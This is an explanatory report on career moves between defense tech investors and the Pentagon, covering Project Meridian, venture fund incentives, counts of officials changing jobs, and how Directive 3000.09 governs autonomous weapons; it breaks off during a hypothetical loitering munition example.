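# Career moves between defense tech investors and the Pentagon, and their effect on autonomous weapons policy

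## Which career moves are at issue, and why do investors differ from older arms contractors?

On September 30, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the weapons that American forces will need in future wars. The study covers autonomy and artificial intelligence, among other fields. *Project Meridian* (Stanciuc, 2026) names two company founders among its three directors: Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, and Palmer Luckey, who co-founded Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons. *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* (McQue and Bowman, 2026) points out that both companies could benefit from the study's recommendations.

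Three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, sued in November. In their *Complaint* (2026), they object that the study has no members who would weigh the public risks of relying on AI in war. According to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026), a Pentagon spokesperson had already answered such worries by saying that MITRE, the nonprofit research organization that manages the study, is responsible for the recommendations and applies conflict-of-interest safeguards.

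The question behind the dispute is larger than one study. People with money or careers in new weapons companies help the Pentagon make decisions, and Pentagon officials leave to join those companies and the funds that own parts of them. Does this traffic change how much freedom the Pentagon gives to weapons that choose their own targets, and how thoroughly it tests them first? (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War.)

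### Outward, inward and part-time moves

"The revolving door" is the usual name for the movement of people between government posts and the firms that government buys from or regulates. An outward move takes someone from the Pentagon to a fund or a company. Chris Lynch, who led a Pentagon software team under Presidents Obama and Trump, made one when he became chief executive of Rebellion Defense, a startup that hoped to sell threat-detection AI software to the military. An inward move goes the other way. Michael Obadal, formerly of Anduril, is now Under Secretary of the Army. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) includes his move among several such cases.

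Part-time roles are harder to classify as career moves because the person never leaves the company. Some people sit on advisory boards. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020 and also backed Rebellion. Others are part-time officers with reserve commissions. In 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as reserve officers, including Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir. Many civilian advisers are legally special government employees, who are part-time or temporary officials under looser ethics rules. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether Musk and Luckey have that status or work as contractors.

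Retired generals have joined the boards of aircraft makers for generations, but defense tech investors are newer employers. These are venture capital or private equity firms that own stakes in companies selling new military technology. Venture firms buy minority stakes in young companies, while private equity firms more often buy whole companies that already have customers. Both make money differently from Lockheed Martin, and that difference affects what an official's former or future colleagues at these firms might want from the Pentagon.

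### How a venture fund earns its money

A venture firm raises a fund from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, and has about ten years, often with a short extension, to invest the money and turn it back into cash. Each year it collects a management fee, commonly around 2 percent of the fund, which covers salaries and rent whether or not the investments do well. The fund's managers can earn more from carried interest, their share of its profits, which is often about 20 percent.

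A venture fund's profit can depend on a single company. Suppose a $500 million fund spends $10 million a year on fees for ten years and puts $20 million into each of twenty startups. Nineteen of them together return $200 million, and the fund's stake in the twentieth sells for $1 billion. The fund takes in $1.2 billion, a profit of $700 million, and the managers' 20 percent comes to $140 million. If the twentieth had returned nothing, the fund would have lost $300 million and the managers would have earned no carried interest. Real funds differ in their terms (some pay carried interest deal by deal, for example), but most venture returns are similarly lopsided. The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* describes the same bet in the arms business, where investors back many startups in the hope that a few will become top-tier contractors.

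A fund can't pay its investors from a stake in a private company until somebody buys the stake, so it needs the company to be sold or listed on the stock market before the fund's term ends. That is difficult when the company sells to the military. Palantir went public in 2020, seventeen years after it was founded, which is much longer than an ordinary fund lasts. Anything that brings forward a large Pentagon order is therefore worth more to investors than the revenue alone.

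A defense startup's valuation also depends on orders it hopes to win, and few companies in other industries rely so heavily on one customer's decisions. Two years after its founding, Rebellion was valued at $1 billion and had $150 million in venture capital, and it kept going for nearly four years on the prospect of a large government contract. In 2023 it failed to get Pentagon funding for its threat-awareness tool, and Lynch resigned. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, concedes that private investors bore the loss, whereas taxpayers usually cover a large contractor's overruns.

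### What an established contractor pays

A former official who joins the board of a large arms manufacturer receives a fee, typically a few hundred thousand dollars a year in cash and stock at big American companies. One who takes a job there receives a salary and a bonus. The pay is generous, but no single rule on autonomy changes it much, because the company's income comes from programs that run for decades. Al Majalla's *Why the Pentagon is turning to AI startups* says that multi-year funding keeps the five largest contractors solvent. By the Quincy Institute's count, the F-35 fighter took 23 years to get from conception to approval for full-rate production, and its manufacturer had income from it for most of that time.

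On a large traditional program, the Pentagon commonly pays most of the cost of developing the weapon, plus a fee to the contractor. Many venture-funded firms instead build the product with their investors' money and then try to sell it. A two-year delay for extra testing can therefore bring an older contractor more paid work, while a venture-funded firm has to keep spending for those two years without sales.

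A new partner at a fund may get a slice of the carried interest, and an executive at a startup usually gets shares or options. These may end up worth nothing, or many times what a board seat pays, depending on whether the company wins its market. The difference from large contractors is one of degree, because they also pay their executives partly in shares, whose value rises with orders, and build autonomous systems of their own.

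### From the Last Supper to the startups

Silicon Valley grew partly out of military spending. Fairchild Semiconductor, founded in 1957, made silicon parts under defense contracts, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded early work on computing and the internet. In the fall of 1993, after the Cold War had ended, Deputy Secretary of Defense William Perry invited about two dozen arms executives to a dinner, later known as the Last Supper, and told them to expect a lasting fall in military spending. Over the next two decades, mergers reduced more than 75 firms to five large contractors: Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon), General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. Together they receive about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract spending, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

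Technology companies had less and less reason to compete for what was left. The consumer internet offered faster growth, and private investors were eager to pay for it. Palantir was an early exception, and it got about $2 million of its first money from In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the US intelligence agencies. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven to bring commercial AI into military work, including the analysis of drone footage. Thousands of Google employees protested against their company's part in it, and Stratton and Kehrt recount how Google then let the contract lapse and promised to stay out of weapons development. (It dropped that promise in 2025.)

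Other founders moved into the work that Google had left. Luckey and his partners started Anduril in 2017, and one of them, Trae Stephens, is also a partner at Founders Fund, a leading investor in military startups. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's Replicator initiative of 2023 aimed to field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems within about two years. In 2025, President Trump issued orders to speed up purchasing and the adoption of AI. Administrations of both parties have therefore supported the change of direction, and part of it came before the recent appointments from the industry.

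Estimates of how much private money followed vary widely. For the early 2020s, the Quincy Institute collected figures ranging from about $6 billion a year for military and aerospace startups, in the Wall Street Journal, to $33 billion for 2022 alone, in the Financial Times. The gap probably reflects different definitions of a defense company. Lobbying is easier to trace. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists looked at nine AI firms that had recent Pentagon awards or owned large stakes in firms that did, and found that their spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. The nine firms had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year. The lobbying totals cover all kinds of defense business, so they show a growing interest in the Pentagon's decisions but not how much of the lobbying, if any, concerned its rules for autonomous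 weapons.

### What autonomy policy covers

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. One example is a drone that a crew sends out to look for tanks and that attacks whatever its software recognizes as a tank. The definition excludes a drone that a pilot steers by radio and a missile that guides itself to a target a soldier has picked.

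Autonomy policy is the Pentagon's set of rules on approving, testing and using autonomous weapons, and military AI more generally. Its central document is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive permits autonomous weapons under certain conditions, including that top officials must approve some of them. Autonomy policy also covers less visible decisions, such as how many trials a targeting program must pass before a unit receives it, or where a commander may switch it on.

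Contract terms on permitted uses also matter. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, OpenAI limited its contribution to functions such as voice control and excluded weapons integration and target selection, while SpaceX and Musk's AI company xAI reportedly worked on the whole project. The suppliers thus accepted very different limits, which the Pentagon's rules did not require.

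Decisions about how many drones to buy and rules on autonomous weapons affect each other, though they are strictly separate matters. Hegseth said that Project Meridian was about capabilities and would not develop new policies. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, reports that the Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, with its own budget and purchasing powers, and that Hegseth suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. Where and when to test is a question of autonomy policy, even when it is part of a buying plan. Gabe Murphy of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense told Turse that the command's purpose was to cut out oversight. Hegseth's explanation is that war now changes faster than the Pentagon's processes.

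### Why loose rules could pay, and why clear ones might

Autonomy is commercially attractive largely because it lets a military use more drones at once. If a person must approve each strike, the number of drones in use is limited by the supply of trained people and of radio links that an enemy cannot jam. Without that requirement, one operator can launch dozens. A rule that lets software make the final choice of target therefore enlarges the market for companies that sell drones and their software. Lighter testing lets those companies sell sooner. For a startup that spends $10 million a month, another year of trials costs $120 million, which it must raise from investors by giving up more of the company. The Quincy Institute fears that this kind of private funding will push weapons into service before anyone has properly assessed the risks. It bases this concern on investors' incentives and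 a history of oversold military technology, but does not identify a particular test that the Pentagon shortened for an investor's sake.

The industry's public demands are also somewhat different because they concern purchasing. Sankar's 2024 essay *The Defense Reformation* called for speed and deregulation, Anduril has urged the Pentagon to buy technology the way private industry does, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz complains that the present system locks founders out. The Pentagon could meet all these demands and still require a company to show that its drone can tell a tank from a school bus. Investors may also have motives other than money. Stephens argues that investment in military technology deters unnecessary wars, and since people tend to invest in what they believe in, an outsider can rarely tell whether he is acting on conviction or financial interest.

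A company can have reasons to want clear, strict rules. Vague rules cost it money when a purchasing officer delays an order because he does not know which approvals a weapon needs, or when engineers must guess what a test will require. A published standard removes that doubt, and a demanding one can keep out cheaper rivals that cannot afford to meet it. A single drone that kills the wrong people could also halt orders for every company in the field. A supplier that stays out of target selection, as OpenAI did in the swarm contest, gains little from permission to automate it.

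These points are inferences from how the firms make money. Nearly every investor in the field would welcome speed and certainty, but their interests differ on the limits themselves. A fund that owns part of a drone maker would gain from shorter trials, while one that owns part of a company selling test software would gain from longer ones.

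## Who has moved, and how many?

Nobody keeps a complete list of the jobs that Pentagon officials take after they leave. From 1969 until the mid-1990s, Congress required some former officials to report their work for defense contractors, and required the contractors to report such hires every year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, repeatedly found problems with the reporting, and lawmakers repealed the requirement. A 2008 law required the Pentagon to keep its written ethics advice to departing officials in a database. According to POGO's *Brass Parachutes*, the Pentagon had still not published that database ten years later, and its inspector general had found gaps in it.

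The available totals come from auditors, watchdog groups and reporters, who each chose which officials and employers to include. They sorted people by rank or by their role in buying weapons. None recorded who had worked on autonomy policy.

### Moves to arms contractors

GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008) is the most careful count and one of the oldest. GAO matched Pentagon records of everyone who had left since January 2001 with tax records and data from 52 companies that had each won more than $500 million in Pentagon contracts in 2005. In 2006, these companies employed about 86,000 former Pentagon employees, military and civilian. Of these, 2,435 had been hired since 2004 and were subject to special employment limits because of their old jobs. They had been generals, admirals, senior civil servants, program managers, contracting officers and others who had worked on purchases. Seven companies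 employed 65 percent of the 2,435, and four employed none.

To see how closely the new jobs resembled the old ones, GAO also asked employers for the job histories of a random sample of 125 former officials. From the answers it estimated that at least 422 former officials could have worked on contracts belonging to their old agency or command, and that at least nine could have worked on contracts they had once overseen or made decisions about. GAO cautioned that neither figure is a count of violations. Former officials may legally work on their old contracts after a waiting period, or at any time if they stay behind the scenes, and the companies gave justifications of this kind for the people in the sample.

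Both estimates depend on what the companies knew and chose to report. GAO could sample only from the 1,263 officials the companies had identified, about half the number in the tax records. The companies also wrote the job histories, and a careless answer could expose them to penalties. Nine is a minimum, and it is hard to tell from the data how much higher the true number might be.

GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) repeated the count with the largest contractors of 2019, which mergers had reduced to 14 companies by the time of the report. These companies employed 1,718 former senior and acquisition officials. This lower total can't be compared directly with the first, which covered far more companies. Three of the seven companies that employed the most former officials in the first count appear in the second under the same names, and all three employed more the second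 time: Northrop Grumman went from 260 to 289, Lockheed Martin from 221 to 253, and General Dynamics from 207 to 287, a combined rise of about 20 percent. Between the two counts, the number of such officials leaving the Pentagon over a six-year period almost tripled, from about 35,000 to about 100,000, so a smaller share of them ended up at these three firms.

About 94 percent of the 1,718 people counted in GAO's 2021 report had been acquisition officials, meaning captains to colonels and mid-level civil servants who managed programs or contracts. Only 102 had been generals, admirals or senior civilian executives. GAO would have left out a mid-level civil servant who drafted rules on autonomous weapons but never managed a purchase, because that person would fit neither category.

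POGO relies on public sources, so it finds senior people more easily than mid-level ones. *Brass Parachutes* covers the senior executives, board members and registered lobbyists of the 20 largest contractors, and counts 645 instances in which one of them had been a senior official, a military officer, a member of Congress or a senior congressional aide. Nearly 90 percent of the instances involved lobbyists, partly because lobbyists have to register, while a former program manager on a contractor's staff appears on no public list. Some lobbyists work for several companies, so the number of people is below 645.

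POGO found at least 380 former Pentagon officials who had become lobbyists, board members, executives or consultants for contractors. Its database covers people who left from 2008 onward, held at least the rank of colonel or a civilian equivalent, and within two years joined an organization with a large financial interest in the Pentagon. For contractors, that meant at least $10 million in Pentagon contracts in a single year. POGO reports that the vast majority of the people it names broke no law. In a later review, POGO (2022) identified 36 officials who left for defense firms in 2021, and said that little public information was available. GAO, which had access to tax records, had found that 14 companies hired 1,718 former Pentagon personnel over about three years. The counts differ partly because they cover different ranks, but much of the gap must come from moves that leave no public record.

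The Quincy Institute studied a much smaller group and could follow almost all of it. *March of the Four-Stars* (Hartung and Fisher, 2023) traced the 32 four-star generals and admirals who retired between June 2018 and July 2023, at least 26 of whom had gone to work for the arms industry. The report's definition of arms industry work is broad, since it treats an advisory role at a software startup the same way as an executive post at Boeing, and one person can appear under several headings.

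The most common destination was a small or medium-sized contractor; 15 of the 32 advised one or served as a director. Only five or six went to one of the ten largest contractors (the brief's summary and main text give different numbers). General Mike Murray, who had led the Army command responsible for modernization, joined the boards of three defense technology firms. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, a former head of US Northern Command, became a senior adviser to Musk at SpaceX.

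Hartung and Fisher also cite GAO's 2021 total as an average of more than 300 moves a year, which is probably too low. GAO counted people the companies had hired in the previous three years and still employed in 2019. That comes to about 570 a year, even without those who had joined and already left.

### Moves to funds

Both GAO reports looked only at the largest contractors, so they would miss a retired admiral who becomes a partner in a venture fund, which normally sells nothing to the Pentagon itself. POGO's $10 million threshold would also exclude most funds and many of the young companies they own. The older methods were least likely to find the people whose incentives differ most from those of people at Lockheed Martin.

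In December 2023, the New York Times reported that more than 50 high-ranking defense officials had joined venture capital firms with investments in military startups, according to a summary by the radio program Texas Standard. They generally worked as "advisors" and often did not register as lobbyists. *From D.C. to VC* (Eliet-Doillet, 2025) cites the same reporting as finding that former officials and officers managed or worked for at least two dozen venture and private equity firms.

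The newspaper count of 50 is much smaller than GAO's 1,718, but both are minimums and they were compiled differently. GAO began with a complete list of people who had left and searched for them at named companies. A newspaper starts with the people its reporters can find, so its count can't show what proportion of departing officials join a fund. An "advisor" may also be someone who takes a paid phone call every few months or someone who works full time and shares in the carried interest. Eliet-Doillet's data contain more than 400 former officials at venture firms, but these officials come from all federal agencies and many levels of seniority.

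The four-star officers give a better indication of proportion. Four of the 32, or one in eight, joined financial firms with large investments in the arms sector within about five years. One was General John Raymond, a former head of US Space Command, who became a managing partner at the private equity firm Cerberus Capital Management. Its co-founder, Stephen Feinberg, later took the second-highest post in the Pentagon. The sample is so small that the proportion would be very different if a couple of the officers had chosen differently.

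Rear Admiral Lorin Selby was the Navy's chief of naval research before he retired and joined Mare Liberum, a fund that invests in maritime technology. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon agreed to make an anchor investment in the fund if it raised another $120 million from private investors. Selby said he had seen a dire need to bring new computing and AI technologies into defense, and the fund's partners regard unmanned vessels as part of their market. Because he was a two-star admiral, he would not have qualified for the Quincy Institute's list even if he had joined Lockheed Martin.

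Private equity firms recruited well-known commanders before the boom in military startups. Semafor's *Military generals report for duty on Wall Street* reports that retired Admiral James Stavridis advised the investment firm Carlyle in 2020, when it wanted to expand a shipyard business. He told the firm to look to the Pacific, because the Navy's center of gravity was moving there. One of Carlyle's companies bought a large shipyard in San Diego, and it later sold the combined business for four times what it had paid. Retired General David Petraeus told Semafor that his group had vetoed between five and ten deals. In this account, both men sold their judgment about where the military was heading and did not ask the Pentagon for anything. That judgment is valuable to an investor even if the adviser never calls a former colleague.

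### Inward moves before 2025

Moves into government are easier to document, because incoming officials must disclose the positions they have held outside it, but harder to count, because nobody has applied one definition across administrations. POGO gives examples from administrations of both parties. President Obama banned lobbyists from working at agencies they had recently lobbied, then almost immediately granted a waiver to William Lynn, a former Raytheon lobbyist, who became Deputy Secretary of Defense. Obama's last deputy secretary, Robert Work, who had set up Project Maven, joined Raytheon's board shortly after he left the government. President Trump's first defense secretary, James Mattis, came from the board of General Dynamics, and Mattis's deputy, Patrick Shanahan, came from Boeing.

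These moves were mostly between the Pentagon and its traditional suppliers. Under President Biden, investment firms became more prominent. His defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, had been a director of Raytheon and a partner in Pine Island Capital, a private equity firm that invested in defense. Austin promised during his confirmation that he would not become a lobbyist after leaving office. When he started a strategic advisory firm in 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Rick Scott, a Republican, wrote to ask him for an explanation, according to Warren's office (2026). The new firm did not in itself break his promise, because advising companies is not the same as lobbying for them.

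The closest precedent for the current disputes comes from the Office of Strategic Capital, which the Pentagon created under Biden to attract private money to military technology. The Hill's *Warren*, a 2023 news report, names two advisers to the office who kept private-sector jobs. Linda Lourie was a senior adviser at WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm with technology and defense clients. Kirsten Bartok Touw was a managing partner at New Vista Capital, a fund that supports young aerospace companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the office was confusing public and private interests. In a letter quoted by the military news site Task & Purpose, Heidi Shyu, the under secretary who oversaw the office, told Warren that private capital now pays for most technology development and that the Pentagon gains lasting advantages by working with trusted investors.

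Eric Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board under presidents of both parties, and he backed Rebellion Defense while he was chair. So before 2025, the Pentagon already had an established practice of using part-time advisers with outside interests. The second Trump administration has appointed investors and founders to higher-ranking posts, and more of them come from companies that make autonomous weapons.

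### Full-time officials since 2025

A nominee for a post that requires Senate confirmation must file a public list of assets, with values in broad ranges, and sign an ethics agreement. The agreement is a letter promising to leave certain positions, sell certain holdings and stay out of certain decisions. It does not show how the official behaves in office, or which friends and former colleagues the official consults.

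Feinberg had more money at stake than most officials when he became Deputy Secretary of Defense in March 2025. He co-founded Cerberus in 1992, and the firm had owned the military contractor DynCorp for a decade. Before his confirmation, he agreed to give up his interests in Cerberus, but Senator Elizabeth Warren's office wrote in July 2026 that he and his immediate family still had financial relationships with it. Warren asked him to cut all ties and to withdraw from any decision involving Cerberus for as long as he holds office. She said he had not replied.

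Warren's office also says that at least three companies "reportedly linked" to Cerberus received contracts under Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense program, and that Feinberg hired several key staff members with Cerberus connections. Even if these reports are accurate, they do not establish that Feinberg chose the contractors. The reference to his family leaves open whether federal conflict rules would treat the family's holdings as his own, because the rules cover the holdings of a spouse or minor child but not those of adult children.

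Semafor's *Pentagon’s Wall Street push draws Democrats’ ire* reports that the Pentagon wanted to recruit about 30 investment bankers from firms such as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley for an Economic Defense Unit. The unit was to invest $200 billion in defense companies over three years and report to two former colleagues of Feinberg. A recruiter promised candidates "unmatched access to top-level government officials and privileged information flow" in a presentation. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office says that salaries could reach $438,000 a year, and complains that nothing appears to prevent the recruits from serving their own financial interests once they return to Wall Street. Because the unit's job was to invest, any effect on rules for autonomous weapons would be indirect, through the companies it financed.

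Michael Obadal, a retired Army officer, has a more direct connection with such weapons. He worked for Anduril before he became Under Secretary of the Army, the service's second-highest civilian post. While the Senate was considering him in 2025, The Intercept reported that he planned to keep his Anduril stock in office. Nominees sometimes revise these plans under pressure from senators, so he may no longer own it. In March 2026 the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Anduril worth up to $20 billion. Obadal was in office by then, but that alone is not evidence that he took part.

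Emil Michael is Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He was a senior executive at Uber until 2017, then ran a publicly listed investment vehicle that merged with a quantum computing company. Although neither job was in weapons, he moved from technology investment to a post with broad responsibility for the Pentagon's AI work.

Owen West was a partner at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, then Assistant Secretary of Defense for special operations in Trump's first term. In January 2026 Hegseth chose him to return to the Pentagon and run the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy from commercial technology companies. West's financial background is in banking and trading, and he also served as a Marine, so calling him simply a defense tech investor would be misleading. But the unit he runs is one of the main customers for the companies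 that such investors own.

Nobody has published a full count of these inward moves. ProPublica came closest, finding that more than three dozen employees, allies and investors connected to Musk, Peter Thiel, Andreessen or Luckey had taken federal roles since January 2025, according to The Next Web's *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*. The figure covers all federal agencies and includes "allies," a looser category than employees or investors, so it cannot be compared with GAO's count of former officials on company payrolls.

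### Reservists and advisers who kept their companies

The Army's reserve unit for technology executives, Detachment 201, began in June 2025 with four members: Shyam Sankar of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former research chief at OpenAI who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They joined as lieutenant colonels, a rank that career officers usually need more than 15 years to reach. They serve part time and did not have to leave their companies. The Army said it would keep them away from projects that could profit them or their employers.

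Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. A contract that size takes months to arrange, so Weil's commission is very unlikely to have caused it. The overlap still shows why the Army's promise matters. These executives work for companies that sell AI to many parts of the Pentagon, so their advice on how the Army should use AI can affect the market for all of those companies, even when no particular contract is being discussed.

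The Defense Policy Board has more influence over strategy and less contact with purchasing. It advises the defense secretary and the Pentagon's policy chief on matters such as military strategy and the shape of the forces. In 2026, after removing the previous members, Hegseth named 13 people to the board, including Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz. The firm owns stakes in Anduril; Skydio, which makes drones; Shield AI, which develops software that flies aircraft without a pilot; and Saronic, which builds autonomous boats. Anduril is worth $61 billion after a recent funding round that Andreessen Horowitz helped lead, according to The Next Web.

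The size of Andreessen's personal stake in each company is not public. Board members who do not otherwise work for the government serve as special government employees and report their finances on a confidential form. He must recuse himself from certain decisions that affect his holdings, but outsiders cannot compare the form with the board's agenda. The Next Web stresses that nothing in the public record suggests improper conduct. It adds that, with so many investments in the field, he might have to recuse himself so often that he would have little left to advise on.

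Andreessen is not typical of the board. Its chair is Robert Lighthizer, a former US trade representative, and its vice chair is Norm Coleman, a former senator. Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, identifies one member, Christopher Williams, whose consulting firm serves large arms manufacturers and venture-backed startups. It also names members from outside the industry, including Daniel McCarthy, the editor of a conservative magazine, who saw no reason for the United States to join Israel's war with Iran in 2025. A critic could reasonably object to Andreessen's seat without believing that investors control the board.

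Project Meridian has a higher concentration of commercial interests among its leaders. Its three directors are Musk, Luckey and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. Engadget's *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey will advise the government* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Gingrich will too. According to Business Standard's *What Project Meridian, led by Musk and Palmer Luckey, means* (2026), the study should produce recommendations on the technological and operational requirements of the next-generation battlefield. A requirement describes what a future weapon must be able to do, and companies then compete to supply it. If the study concluded that American forces need large swarms of autonomous drones, for example, Anduril and SpaceX would both be well placed to sell them.

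Musk and Luckey still run or help run their companies, and neither has had to sell shares to take part in the study. This alone does not establish that either man has steered the study toward his own products, and the Pentagon relies on MITRE's safeguards to prevent that.

How much outsiders can find out about Musk and Luckey depends on their legal status. Musk was a special government employee in early 2025, when he led the administration's cost-cutting effort, and the White House said his financial disclosure would be confidential. If he and Luckey have that status in Project Meridian, they will probably file confidential disclosures too. If they work as contractors to MITRE, they may not have to file a government disclosure.

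## Which decisions limit autonomous weapons, and who makes them?

Two of the Pentagon's recent arrivals from finance and technology have formal powers over autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, is one of three officials who must approve many such weapons before full development begins. Stephen Feinberg, the Deputy Secretary, can waive that approval. Musk, Luckey and Andreessen have no vote on individual weapons. The staff group that supports the reviews is open only to active-duty troops and full-time or permanent part-time government employees, so part-time advisers cannot join it.

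The directive is Pentagon policy, not law, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, approved the 2023 version. President Trump ordered another update in June 2026, but none had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to who decides what.

### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once someone has activated it. If it is operator-supervised, a person can watch and stop an attack, but the weapon does not wait for permission. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may still search for possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and home in on the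 target.

An operator may also pick a "specific target group," such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not count as a group. If an operator sends a drone to attack any tank of a certain model, the software chooses which one, so the weapon is autonomous.

The line is less clear in battle. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the law and security journal Just Security, describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The definition does not settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

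Classification also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognize and track targets by themselves and might count as autonomous on technical grounds. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack, which makes the drone semi-autonomous rather than autonomous. If the military intends to use a weapon both with and without that step, the directive treats it as autonomous.

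The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones or systems that are not weapons. A program that suggests targets to staff officers might not count as a weapon, although its errors can also kill people. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 NOTUS news report, says that Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran. The report also describes a mistaken American strike on a girls' school, reportedly because of outdated data. The directive's rules for approving a weapon would not have caught that kind of mistake.

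### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with every weapon it covers. It does not define "appropriate." In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances in which a weapon operates.

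The standard also does not require a person to control the weapon by hand. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, but that it can then operate autonomously. All the human judgment may therefore come before launch.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop," someone who approves each attack, though many people believe it does. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for defenses against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorize an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls him "simply wrong." When the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, Michael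 Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for the update, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense.

In June 2026, after Directive 3000.09 had been reissued, a Pentagon official still told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop." The directive does not contain that phrase. The official may have been describing military practice. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also of no Pentagon statement ruling it out. A practice offers less protection than a rule, because a new weapon with the right approvals could end it.

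The directive does impose other limits. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. Trained operators must understand what it is doing and have clear procedures for switching its functions off. Designers must also minimize the chance and consequences of failures, though the directive defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and officials decide what is acceptable.

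### Who sets and runs the tests

Every weapon under the directive must undergo hardware and software checks, then realistic tests, however the Pentagon buys it. Testers must look for unexpected behavior and assume an enemy who adapts. If a weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms. Software changes after the first operational tests require further testing.

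The directive sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum error rate. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the standards for tests during development, including minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions, oversees the standards for later tests. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on testing AI.

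The military services run the tests themselves. The operational testing director approves test plans only for major programs and others the director's office oversees. A cheap drone could easily fall outside that group, in which case the service that wants it would plan its tests.

Program offices may not follow written standards. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October 2026 report by congressional auditors on Pentagon AI projects, including weapons that recognize targets. Officials acknowledged that the projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. This did not necessarily breach Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's AI principles but leaves officials to turn those principles into testable requirements.

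### Which weapons need senior review

The directive calls for two rounds of senior review. Before formal development, a weapon needs the approval of the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees purchasing, replaces the research under secretary. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

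- semi-autonomous weapons, provided the military does not intend to use them in an autonomous mode as well
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel (equipment rather than people) as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, also against materiel only
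- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of electronic jamming

Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and the usual purchasing approvals. The exemptions for defense cover situations in which a person might react too slowly, such as a volley of missiles approaching a ship.

In the first round, the three officials must verify seven points about the design and the plans for it. These include whether commanders can exercise appropriate judgment, whether the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and whether the planned tests are demanding enough given the harm an unintended attack could do. The second round also has seven points, but by then the officials should have test results, training materials and a completed legal review.

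### A loitering munition in the review process

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose the Army wants one that works without a radio link. A soldier marks a square on a map, ten kilometers on each side, and sets a 40-minute limit. The drone searches the square and attacks the first enemy tank its software recognizes.

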